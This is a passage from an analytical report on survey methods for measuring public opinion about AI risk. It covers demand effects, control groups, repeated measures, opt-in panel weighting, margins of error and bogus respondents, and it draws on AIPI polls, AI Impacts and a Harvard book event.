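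The remedy is to put more people in the placebo group than in any single message group, because every message is compared with the placebo group. With ten messages, the most efficient placebo group is about three times (√10) as large as each message group. A sponsor with 500 respondents would then have about 120 in the placebo group and 38 for each message. Many sponsors would be reluctant to spend about a quarter of their budget on people who never see their messages.

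### Counterarguments and answer scales

In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 80. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in the later rounds estimates rose overall.

It concluded that the counterarguments had caused the reversal, which is plausible, though the rounds involved different people and nobody had randomly assigned the counterarguments. If the counterarguments did cause it, a test in which people read only the warning is a poor guide to how the warning will do in a debate. Adding a reply to each counterargument, as another comment suggested, might reverse the direction again. The result is also slight evidence against strong demand effects, because people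 eager to please a researcher showing them arguments for AI risk should have gone up. However, presenting both sides makes it less obvious what the researcher wants.

Respondents entered their probabilities in a text box, on a slider or by pressing a button for a range. People using the slider changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People using buttons gave substantially lower first answers. AI Impacts suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

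Buttons that offer ranges can also exaggerate small changes and hide large ones. AI Impacts calculated averages by treating each range as roughly its geometric mean, so 1–5% counts as √(1 × 5), or 2.2%, and 5–25% counts as 11.2%. A person whose estimate rose from 4% to 6% would appear to have moved by 9 points, while someone who went from 6% to 24% would appear not to have moved. Control groups largely solve this problem if both groups use the same scale, but comparing results across surveys with different scales is still risky.

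### An evening at Harvard

These problems also arise outside online panels, as in the survey that Kestin and Soares ran at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares argued his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

The median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only about 6 points. The gap comes from the answer scale, which had seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%. The reported medians are the midpoints of those two ranges, so the median could only stay at 50% or jump 20 points, and a few people crossing the 60% line could have been enough to make it jump. The mean is the better summary here, though it also depends on treating every answer as the middle of its range.

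Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares report that this result is 3,734 times more likely if upward moves were as common as they observed than if people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the shift. But the result doesn't show whether the arguments or the social pressure of the occasion caused it, because both would move people upward.

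About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, but only 89 answered both times, so 40 people gave a first answer and no second one. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been 4.4 points, instead of the 6.4 found among the 89. The rise would disappear only if the 40 people's answers had fallen by about 14 points on average. Drop-out therefore probably didn't create the whole effect, although it could have inflated it.

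The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who start with such views may be unusually receptive to similar arguments, or their estimates may have little room to rise.

Kestin and Soares put most weight on a pattern across levels of familiarity:

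| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what we would expect if the arguments persuaded people who hadn't heard them before. But newcomers also have the least settled opinions, and might be the quickest to give the answer the speaker seems to want. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone just shaken by the talk might feel that she had known very little before it. The falls among experts come from two people.

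Kestin and Soares also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. The pattern could also reflect demand effects, since someone who wanted to show that the talk had worked would probably raise both answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure without eliminating it.

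The organisers could easily have added a control by asking a random half of the audience for their estimates before the talk and the other half afterwards. Nobody would then have answered twice, so neither consistency nor rereading could have affected the comparison. The result would have been less precise, though. If estimates had a standard deviation of 28 points and 90 people answered in each half, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, which is larger than the rise that Kestin and Soares found. The design also wouldn't have removed the audience's wish to please Soares.

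### Telling people the hypothesis

We can measure demand effects by making the hint stronger for some people and seeing whether their answers change. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this in five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. They repeated five well-known designs from political science. In one, participants read about a welfare recipient who was either unlucky or lazy. In another, they considered whether to attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons and either was or wasn't a democracy.

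Before each experiment, a computer randomly decided whether participants would learn what the researchers hoped to find. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated:

demand effect = treatment effect when people know the hypothesis − treatment effect when they don't

In one version, some participants read that people were expected to prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party, while others read the opposite prediction. The opposite prediction is useful because people who already prefer friendly outlets might not respond differently after reading the first one, even if they are eager to please.

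| What participants learned | Where they came from | Change in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| A hint, or the hypothesis itself | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks | None that helped the hypothesis |
| One of two opposite predictions | Mechanical Turk | None detected |
| The hypothesis, with a $0.25 bonus for supporting it | Mechanical Turk | Up 14 points in the experiment on war, 5 in the one on welfare |
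| The same hypothesis and bonus | Qualtrics, a survey vendor | None detected |

Mummolo and Peterson conclude that worries about demand effects in survey experiments may be largely exaggerated. Their Mechanical Turk participants could give the answers the researchers expected when paid to, but didn't do so without payment. Some hadn't noticed the hypothesis. Only about a third could pick it out of a list without being told, and stating it outright raised that share by less than 20 percentage points in the first survey. Inattention protects a survey against demand effects, but it also means that many people miss the message.

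Mummolo and Peterson also worked out a worst case for demand effects. Participants who had guessed the purpose of one experiment, 38% of the sample, showed a treatment effect 6 points larger in the next, a difference that could easily be chance. If the whole difference came from wanting to please the researchers, it would inflate the overall effect by 0.38 × 6, or between 2 and 3 points. Mummolo and Peterson then subtracted 3 points from 40 published effects. Four effects that had not been statistically significant changed sign, and two others lost their significance.

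A bias of 2 or 3 points is small next to the 18-point effect in the pooled experiments, but it matters a great deal in tests of AI risk messages, where effects can be that small or smaller. The average rise in the AI Impacts experiment was 1.3 points, and the messages on Grow Progress's sample results screen moved vote choice by 2 or 3 points. Mummolo and Peterson make an exception for studies that look for very small effects, which they say demand effects could distort.

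### Putting bounds on the wish to please

A researcher who can't eliminate demand effects may still be able to say how large they could be. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes giving participants hints in opposite directions. Some read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" do more of something "than they normally would", and others read that the researchers expect them to do less. If these hints are stronger than any already present in the study, and if people generally follow such hints rather than defy them, the result without demand effects must lie between the two groups' results.

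These invented figures show how it would work for a warning about AI, with each cell giving the share of people who say they are concerned:

| | Told that researchers expect more concern | Told that researchers expect less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Read the warning | 62% | 58% |
| Read an irrelevant text | 52% | 48% |

To find the smallest effect consistent with the data, we assume that demand effects raised the answers of people who read the warning and lowered those of the control group. Correcting for both gives 58 − 52, or 6 points. The opposite assumption gives the largest effect, 62 − 48, or 14 points. A sponsor could then claim that the warning raised concern by between 6 and 14 points, before allowing for sampling error, whatever respondents guessed it wanted to hear.

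de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 online participants. The gap between the two pushes averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question with opinion near an even split, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a gap of that size would be about 6.5 points. If the upward and downward pushes are equally strong, each moves answers by about 3 points, close to Mummolo and Peterson's worst case.

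They also tested a much stronger request, telling some participants they would "do us a favor" by doing more than normal and others by doing less. The gap then averaged 0.6 standard deviations, equivalent to 30 points on the same kind of question. So participants do respond when a researcher openly asks for help.

The method is less precise. With 1,000 people divided among the four cells, 250 in each, every bound has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary experiment with two groups of 500. A less demanding option is to give both groups the same push. If everyone reads that the researchers expect more concern, the hint is the same with and without the message, so subtracting one group's result from the other's should remove its effect. In an experiment on how hard people worked for pay, de Quidt and colleagues found that estimates made this way were all within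 10% of the ordinary estimate.

### When the sponsor's purpose is obvious

A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. An advocacy group could reasonably cite this in its defence. Mummolo and Peterson told participants the hypothesis outright and it made no detectable difference, and a respondent who works out that a survey is meant to make her worry about AI knows no more than those participants did.

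But those participants had no particular reason to care how the experiments came out. People who dislike AI may want a poll to show alarm, and people who distrust activists may want it to fail. De Quidt and colleagues treat respondents' preferences about the findings as a separate problem from the wish to please the researcher, so their estimates don't cover these preferences. These preferences could also push the result either way, since an advocacy group's name might raise concern among its sympathisers and lower it among everyone else.

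The purpose of many AI risk tests is also easier to guess. Mummolo and Peterson's participants usually saw one version of a text and answered once, so they had to guess what other people were reading. In a before-and-after test, people can tell from the repeated question that the researcher is looking for a change, and from the text in between which direction the researcher expects. The economists Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, whom de Quidt and colleagues quote, expect demand effects to be stronger when the same person sees several conditions.

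Demand effects are an even greater risk at live events. Psychologists first described them in laboratories, where participants could pick up cues from the experimenter in person, and Mummolo and Peterson think they are unlikely in automated online surveys. At Harvard, the man whose argument was being tested stood in front of the audience. The bounding method might not work there, because the bounds are valid only if the deliberate hint is stronger than the hints people have already received. Attendees would have learned nothing new from being told that the organisers expected them to become more concerned.

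Demand effects are probably a minor worry in an online experiment with a control group and an effect of 10 points, even if the sponsor is an advocacy group. If the effect is only 2 points, they are a serious rival explanation. When a public talk without a control group produces a rise of 6 points, nobody can say how much of it came from politeness.

Hiding the sponsor until the end of the survey is an obvious precaution, but it raises an ethical problem, since some respondents would not have chosen to help that organisation had they known. A sponsor could name itself afterwards and let people withdraw their answers. But if more people withdraw after reading the warning than after reading the placebo, the two groups are no longer comparable.

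Naming the sponsor to a random half of respondents at the start would be more informative. Comparing the treatment effect in the two halves would show whether the name changes that effect. With 1,000 people, the comparison has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a single survey of that size could detect only a very large difference. A sponsor that runs surveys regularly could combine the results.

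### Asking twice with a control group

Before-and-after questions are still worth asking if there is a control group. People's first answers explain most of the variation in their second answers, so adjusting for them makes a treatment effect easier to detect. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies. It found that asking twice gave much more precise results than asking once and tended to produce the same effects, and it encourages researchers to ask twice.

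In a larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on three samples, with 13,163 Americans in all. They randomly chose which experiments each person would answer once and which twice. Asking twice shrank the effects modestly, by about 20% on average (95% interval 11% to 29%). The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly recalled whether they had changed their answers, so people may have been trying to stay consistent with their first answer. Jordan and colleagues treat that analysis as only suggestive, because the message itself affects who recalls correctly.

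In their three experiments where different people saw different messages, asking twice also cut the standard error by between 31% and 48%, typically about 41%. To see how this trade works out, suppose that a message really raises support by 3 points and that each group has 500 people:

| | Asked once | Asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 1.9 points |
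| Typical total error | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |

The total error combines the bias and the standard error (√(0.6² + 1.9²) = 2.0). Asking twice gives a slightly low answer on average, but it is usually closer to the truth than asking once. The gain in precision matches that from nearly tripling the sample. However, *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that such gains assume the sample stays the same size, and a longer survey may lose people.

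The distance between the two questions doesn't seem to matter much. Jordan and colleagues varied it and found only a tiny difference. About 30% of people gave a different second answer, and half of those said their view hadn't changed. They had probably forgotten their first answer, which would make it hard to stay consistent with it.

Sponsors often go further and ask the same person again after each of several arguments. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found that this produced larger effects than the usual design. They think each repetition invites people to revise their answers. Answering again after every argument makes that invitation more obvious than answering twice in a long survey, which may explain why Jordan and colleagues found that effects shrank instead. A sponsor comparing ten messages could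 tolerate the inflation only if it were the same for all of them.

Earlier messages can also change how people respond to later ones. Someone who has just read about engineered pandemics may not have much worry left for a message about jobs. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, examine the simplest case, in which each person sees two versions in random order. If the influence of the earlier version differs on average between the two orders by an amount δ, then:

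average estimate from both answers = true effect + δ/2

Researchers often run a statistical test for δ and combine the answers if they find nothing. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has too little power to be reliable. They took an experiment in which people supported spending on "welfare" less than spending on "assistance to the poor", by 0.28 on a three-point scale, and added an artificial δ of 0.20. This should reduce the combined estimate by more than a third, to about 0.18, yet the test did not detect it. Random order is therefore not enough by itself. Sponsors can protect themselves by also reporting the result from the first message each person saw, which no earlier message could have affected.

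### Whether the effect lasts

AI Impacts and Kestin and Soares both collected the second answer in the same session as the message, so neither study can show whether people stayed concerned long enough to vote or contact a legislator. A rise in concern that disappears by the following week is about equally useless to a campaign whether people were briefly persuaded or were only being polite.

The best check is to ask again weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention the earlier one. This also weakens demand effects, because respondents are less likely to connect the question with the message. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study in which the political scientists Druckman and Leeper used several surveys to track how long the framing of an issue influenced people. Druckman and Leeper asked a key question only in the last survey, so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to stick to an earlier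 answer.

Follow-ups are expensive because the effects are probably smaller and some people don't come back. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, and if 30% don't return, the sponsor has to start with nearly six times as many (4/0.7). Those who return may also be the people who found the subject interesting. The control group needs the same follow-up because a news story about AI in the meantime could raise concern in both groups. Without that comparison, a message's effect could seem to have lasted when it had worn off.

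## Who is in the panel and what the margin of error leaves out

Kestin and Soares questioned people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, an audience that clearly doesn't represent the public. Members of an opt-in online panel have also chosen to take part, but readers can easily miss this because pollsters weight the answers to match the population and publish a margin of error, as they would for a random sample.

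### How an opt-in sample comes together

People join opt-in panels through advertisements, websites that reward them for completing surveys, or by signing up directly. A pollster can buy respondents from one panel company or from an exchange that pools people from many sources. AIPI gets its respondents from Cint, which is an exchange.

Buyers often set quotas, such as a fixed number of women aged 18 to 29, and the supplier lets people in until each quota is full. This controls how many young women take part, but not which ones. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a sample of 5,154 adults bought from the research company PureSpectrum, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region.

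Pollsters who use probability samples start from a list that covers nearly everyone. For most of the large American panels, they pick home addresses at random and mail the people who live there an invitation to take surveys online. Only people who are invited can join, though they can decline.

### When weighting removes bias

After the interviews, the pollster gives each respondent a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

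Suppose a quarter of adults are technology enthusiasts, and that enthusiasts join panels at three times the rate of everyone else. They will then make up half the panel. Suppose also that 40% of enthusiasts and 60% of other people are concerned about AI:

concern in the population = 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55%

concern in the panel = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50%

A pollster who asks about interest in technology and knows the true share of enthusiasts can correct this completely by weighting the responses. Each enthusiast gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and everyone else gets 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which brings the result back to 55%.

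Most pollsters weight by age and other demographics instead. Let half of adults be under 50, and let enthusiasm be more common among them:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts in the population | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Enthusiasts in the panel | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| Concerned in the population | 52% | 58% | 55% |
| Concerned in the panel | 47% | 55% | 50% |

People under 50 make up 60% of this panel, so weighting by age reduces their influence. The estimate rises from 50% to 50.8%, which removes about a sixth of the error. The rest remains because each age group still has too many enthusiasts. Recruiting ten times as many people from the same panel wouldn't reduce the remaining error.

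In general, weighting removes the bias if, within each group the pollster weights on, the people who joined the panel would answer like those who didn't. If they wouldn't, weighting can increase the bias. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, give the example of a political survey that too few less-educated people answer. If those who do answer are unusually interested in politics, giving them extra weight makes the public look more interested than it is.

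Enthusiasm for technology probably affects how people answer AI polls. In a probability-based survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy AI users had a negative view of AI and 23% a positive one, compared with 46% and 11% of people who didn't use it. Heavy users made up about 40% of the sample. If they had made up 60%, the overall negative share would have been about 39% instead of 42%. Having too many heavy users in a sample would therefore have a modest effect, and it would make the public look less worried than it is, which would not help AIPI. Other biases could make it look more worried. For instance, people who fill in surveys for small payments may worry more about losing work.

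AIPI did not weight its June poll by any measure of how much people use technology, whereas the Rutgers survey included internet use in its weighting. AIPI did weight by 2024 vote, which is a useful precaution. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed 11,114 people from a Cint marketplace just after the 2024 election, without weighting by vote. The sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, which was nearly right, but only because two errors offset each other. Once Mercer screened out suspected fake respondents, who tended to say they had voted for Trump, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the screening method.

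A sponsor could also try several sets of weights and keep the one that gives the results it prefers. OPRE (2024), a brief from a US government research office, reports that many researchers think estimates from opt-in panels depend too heavily on such adjustments, and that someone could manipulate them. AIPI has used much the same weighting variables in its polls since 2024, which is mildly reassuring.

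### Pew's comparison with known facts

Researchers can measure the remaining errors by asking about things for which the government has good figures. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes one such test from 2021. Pew asked the same questions of about 5,000 adults from each of six sources, three opt-in and three probability-based, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as health, work and voting. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels.

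The errors differed greatly by age and ethnicity, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* shows:

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Ages 18–29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
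| Ages 65 and over | 2.6 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |

Better weighting would probably not have closed the gap. Pew Research Center had weighted all six samples on 12 variables, including internet use, religion and volunteering, so it had corrected for more than AIPI does. Pew attributes much of the error to people who answered "yes" to almost anything. Many of them probably also lied about their age or ethnicity, and weighting can't correct for traits that respondents have made up.

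Enns and Marshall, who work for the survey firm Verasight, object to drawing general conclusions from this test. Two of the three opt-in samples came wholly or partly from exchanges, and all three used simple quotas, while some firms select respondents more carefully. They also argue that probability samples have lost much of their advantage because only about 2 or 3 percent of people invited now take part. Enns and a colleague analysed 81 probability-based polls of likely voters from the last two months of the 2020 campaign. All 81 overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and their average error was larger than that of the opt-in polls.

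The decline in response rates is a serious problem. In Pew's own test, all three probability panels overestimated 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because civic-minded people are more willing to join, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points. But the objection about exchanges doesn't help AIPI, which buys from one, and Pew's least accurate sample, with an average error of 6.4 points, came entirely from an exchange.

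Both sides also have a financial interest in the debate. Verasight sells opt-in samples as well as probability samples. In *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) warn against nonprobability samples on behalf of NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs a probability panel.

We can't simply add 5.8 points to the uncertainty of every AI poll, because Pew measured facts about people's lives that could be checked against official records, and no such record shows how many Americans want AI regulated. The errors were also largest for uncommon experiences, such as receiving food stamps, which the opt-in samples overstated by 16 points on average. Even an error that large wouldn't reverse AIPI's weakest result for federal oversight, a 59–23 lead for national-security testing. If we moved 16 points from supporters to opponents,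 supporters would still lead 43–39.

### What ±4.2 points measures

For a simple random sample of *n* people, with opinion near an even split, the 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

With AIPI's 1,007 respondents, this gives 3.09 points, but AIPI reported 4.2. The difference probably comes from weighting, since a result is less stable when some people count for much more than others. The design effect measures how much weighting increases the variance:

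design effect = (4.2/3.09)² = 1.85

effective sample = 1,007/1.85 = about 545

So AIPI's weighted poll is about as precise as a random sample of 545 people. The same calculation works for any poll that publishes its size and margin:

| Poll | People | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, California, July 2024 | 1,000 | ±5.2 | 2.8 | 355 |
| AIPI, toss-up House districts, January 2026 | 2,830 | ±2.4 | 1.7 | 1,670 |
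| AIPI, states with competitive Senate races, February 2026 | 3,969 | ±2.1 | 1.8 | 2,180 |
| AIPI, national, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 545 |
| AP-NORC, national, September 2026 | 2,140 | ±2.9 | 1.9 | 1,140 |

The last row is a survey by NORC and the Associated Press, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). NORC recruits its panel by probability methods, yet its design effect is about the same as AIPI's in June, so we can't use a design effect to judge whether a sample is biased. It measures only how much precision the pollster lost by weighting the sample to match its targets.

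Weighting reduced the precision of AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047 by an unusual amount. The poll surveyed 1,000 Californians, but after weighting its results were only as precise as those from a simple random sample of 355. AIPI had also weighted the sample by "survey engagement", which may explain part of the loss. Readers who see the figure of 1,000 would probably expect a much more precise result.

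Results for subgroups are even less precise. The AI Policy Institute reports, under the heading "Partisan differences are negligible", that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch for the most powerful AI. It interviewed about 339 Republicans. If it interviewed a similar number of Democrats, and the design effect was the same in both parties, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so the real gap could be zero or as large as 12 points. Both parties clearly favoured the idea, but the poll is too small to show that they favoured it equally.

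These calculations all treat the weighted sample as if it were random. The random draw justifies this in a probability sample, at least before people start to refuse. An opt-in poll has no random draw, so its margin of error depends on the assumption that weighting has removed any important difference between panel members and everyone else. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues conclude in a review that inference from such samples depends entirely on models.

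In the technology example, where the assumption fails, an unweighted poll of 1,000 panel members would report 50% concerned, plus or minus 3.1 points, a range that excludes the true figure of 55%. If the pollster weighted by interest in technology, the design effect would be the average squared weight, (0.5² + 1.5²)/2, or 1.25. The poll would then report the correct figure of 55%, but with a larger margin of error of 3.5 points.

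The pollsters' association AAPOR has discouraged reporting a margin of sampling error for opt-in samples. At its 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer quoted its position that such a margin is "misleading" and its advice to avoid calling these samples representative (Langer, 2026). AAPOR's guidance does let pollsters describe precision in other terms. AAPOR (2016) lists four common approaches for opt-in samples, including the simple random sample formula, and gives examples of how to report each. Under AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), pollsters who use probability samples should report their sampling error and discuss whether it accounts for the design effect. According to NORC (2025), statisticians still have no agreed way to estimate variance for opt-in samples.

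AIPI's margin of error seems to account for weighting, which is better than quoting 3.1 points. But AIPI doesn't say in its report how it calculated the margin or what it assumed about the panel.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose publishing a total margin of error that includes bias as well as chance:

total margin of error = √(largest plausible bias² + standard error²)

AIPI's margin of error of 4.2 points implies a standard error of 4.2/1.96, or 2.1 points. If we allow for a bias of up to 5.8 points, Pew's average error for opt-in samples, the total error is √(5.8² + 2.1²), or 6.2 points. With ten times as many respondents, it would still be about 5.8 points. The largest plausible bias is hard to choose, and a sponsor could pick a small one, but it would have to defend that choice in public.

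### AIPI's check against YouGov

AIPI offers one piece of evidence that its panel is sound. In 2023 it paid YouGov to ask some of its questions again, with the same wording and target population. AIPI says the results "tracked closely across items", but it doesn't report how many questions were repeated or how far apart the answers were. A sponsor could describe a gap of 3 points or 8 points as close. The check was also about three years old when AIPI cited it.

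If the answers matched, that would be evidence against a problem specific to AIPI's supplier or to the way it processed the data. It wouldn't rule out a bias that both panels share, because YouGov also draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* explains. In the technology example, two panels that both attracted enthusiasts at three times the normal rate would produce the same wrong figure of 50%.

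Comparing opt-in panels only with each other can miss an error they all share. According to Pew Research Center, about 0.1% of American adults received three or four of the main government benefits in a year, but Pew's three opt-in samples put the share at between 6% and 9%.

The obvious remedy is to ask a probability panel a few of the same questions in the same week and publish both sets of answers. AIPI could choose its most quoted questions, such as those on an off switch and on mandatory standards. A close match would be much better evidence than the YouGov check, though it would not rule out a bias shared by everyone willing to answer surveys.

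### What survives a change of sample

Without such a test, we have to compare AIPI's results with answers to similar questions from other samples. Roser excluded opt-in polls, so all five of his surveys used probability methods. We can't use them to measure how much the type of panel matters, but they also found a negative balance of public opinion, so opt-in panels didn't create it.

In AIPI's June poll, 56% of respondents were concerned, close to the 52% that the Pew Research Center (2026) found on its probability panel that month. The gap between the parties was also similar, with 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans concerned in AIPI's poll, compared with 56% and 49% in Pew's. The shares who were excited differed more, but the two polls also offered different middle answers.

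Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast, with fairly similar answer options:

| Survey in 2026 | Type of sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Probability | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Opt-in | 71% | – | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Opt-in | 59% to 71%, depending on party | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September | Probability | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

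Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Labow report almost the same majority, seven months apart. YouGov's opt-in results (2026) are similar or somewhat higher. A politician who had read any of these surveys could safely say that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in September that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac called random landline and cell phone numbers for its previous AI poll, in March, according to Roser. The 86% is higher than the 71% who supported mandatory safety tests in AIPI's poll. One reason may be that AIPI offered "not sure" on screen, while people on the phone usually have to volunteer it. The majority for oversight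 in AIPI's poll doesn't seem to result from its use of an opt-in panel.

The age pattern looks much less reliable. AIPI calls age the widest demographic split in its study, with concern at 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those aged 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from February and March found the opposite pattern, with 53% of adults under 30 holding a negative view of AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

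The questions and the populations differed, with AIPI surveying likely voters. AIPI also asked about concern after a series of questions about catastrophic risks, which may have affected older people's answers more. But Pew found that errors in opt-in samples were largest for young adults. If some of AIPI's "young" respondents were clicking at random, they would have moved that group's results away from what young people actually think. A campaign deciding which generation to address shouldn't rely on AIPI's age figures until someone has asked the same question on a probability panel.

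### Treatment effects often carry over better

A sponsor can measure how much a message changes opinion using a panel that is more or less concerned than the public, as long as the message has the same effect on both. If a message raises concern by 4 points among both technology enthusiasts and everyone else, the panel in the example will produce the right estimate however many enthusiasts it contains.

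In 2018, the political scientists Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix compared 27 survey experiments with replications on a different kind of sample. They found that treatment effects from convenience samples generally matched those from nationally representative ones, and that effects mostly varied little between types of people. This is good news for sponsors who run randomised tests on cheap panels, though the experiments covered many political subjects and weren't specifically about AI.

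An effect fails to carry over when it depends on a trait that is more common in the panel. Suppose the message raises concern by 2 points among enthusiasts and 6 points among others:

effect in the population = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5 points

effect in the panel = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 points

That error is tolerable. But if the message lowers enthusiasts' concern by 3 points, perhaps because it irritates them, and raises everyone else's by 3, the true average effect is a 1.5-point increase, while the average effect in the panel is zero. A warning about chatbots might well affect people who use them every day differently from people who never have. A sponsor can check for this by asking about AI use before the message and reporting the effect separately for heavy users and others, although it would need a large sample to detect a difference.

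Some randomised comparisons have also given different answers on different panels. Mummolo and Peterson, for instance, offered respondents a bonus for confirming the hypothesis, which changed the results on Mechanical Turk but had no detectable effect on Qualtrics. Mercer randomly varied the order of two answers to a question about undocumented immigrants. The share who said these immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was 9 points higher when that answer came first, but only 4 points higher after he removed people who had failed trap questions. Careless respondents can therefore exaggerate the effect of answer order, but they would probably shrink the effect of a message, because people who don't read it can't be persuaded by it.

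Rankings such as the Seismic Foundation's lack this advantage because they have no control group. Their scores depend on who was in the panels, just as measured levels of concern do. If the panels had a larger share of parents than the public does, for example, messages about children could have scored higher than they would among the public.

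## Careless, fake and simulated respondents

Weighting assumes that each completed questionnaire records what a real person thinks. When a survey pays people to take part, that assumption can fail in four ways. Some people don't read the questions. Some say yes to everything because they expect agreement to earn them the reward. Some lie about who they are to qualify. Some have software answer for them.

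Researchers often can't tell careless respondents from fake ones, since the same person may lie to get into a survey and then tick "yes" all the way down. Many therefore count "bogus" respondents, meaning people who make no effort to answer truthfully. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived abroad, repeatedly wrote comments that didn't fit the question, or approved of everything. These people made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples and 1% of the two panels that recruit by post. They leaned heavily towards positive answers, with 78% approving of President Trump and 84% approving of Obama's health care law.

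Mercer used a different test on Cint's marketplace in 2024. He asked about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim:

| Claim | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Has visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Received money in 2023 from a federal agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Has served on a Polar-class icebreaker (only two were ever built) | 8% |
| Uses Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist | 6% |

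Eighteen per cent of respondents made at least one of these claims. The problem may have grown since the earlier study, but the two studies used different definitions and suppliers, so comparing their rates can't show that it did.

Lies about identity are harder to catch. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 experiment in which 24% of the opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of everyone else. Pew suspects that bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. A simpler possible explanation for ethnicity is that surveys often ask about it with a yes-or-no question, so people who answer yes to everything are counted as Hispanic.

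### What bad answers do to a result

Inattentive people dilute a treatment effect. If a share *p* of the sample ignores the message and the true effect on everyone else is *t*, the experiment will find on average:

measured effect = (1 − p) × t

If 15% of respondents ignore the message, a 4-point effect shrinks to 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 points. The sponsor then needs about 38% more respondents to detect it equally reliably. People who answer yes to every question shrink treatment effects in the same way, because they say yes with or without the message.

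They can do the opposite to the share of people who hold a view. Suppose 5% of a sample says yes at random 70% of the time:

measured share = 0.95 × true share + 0.05 × 70%

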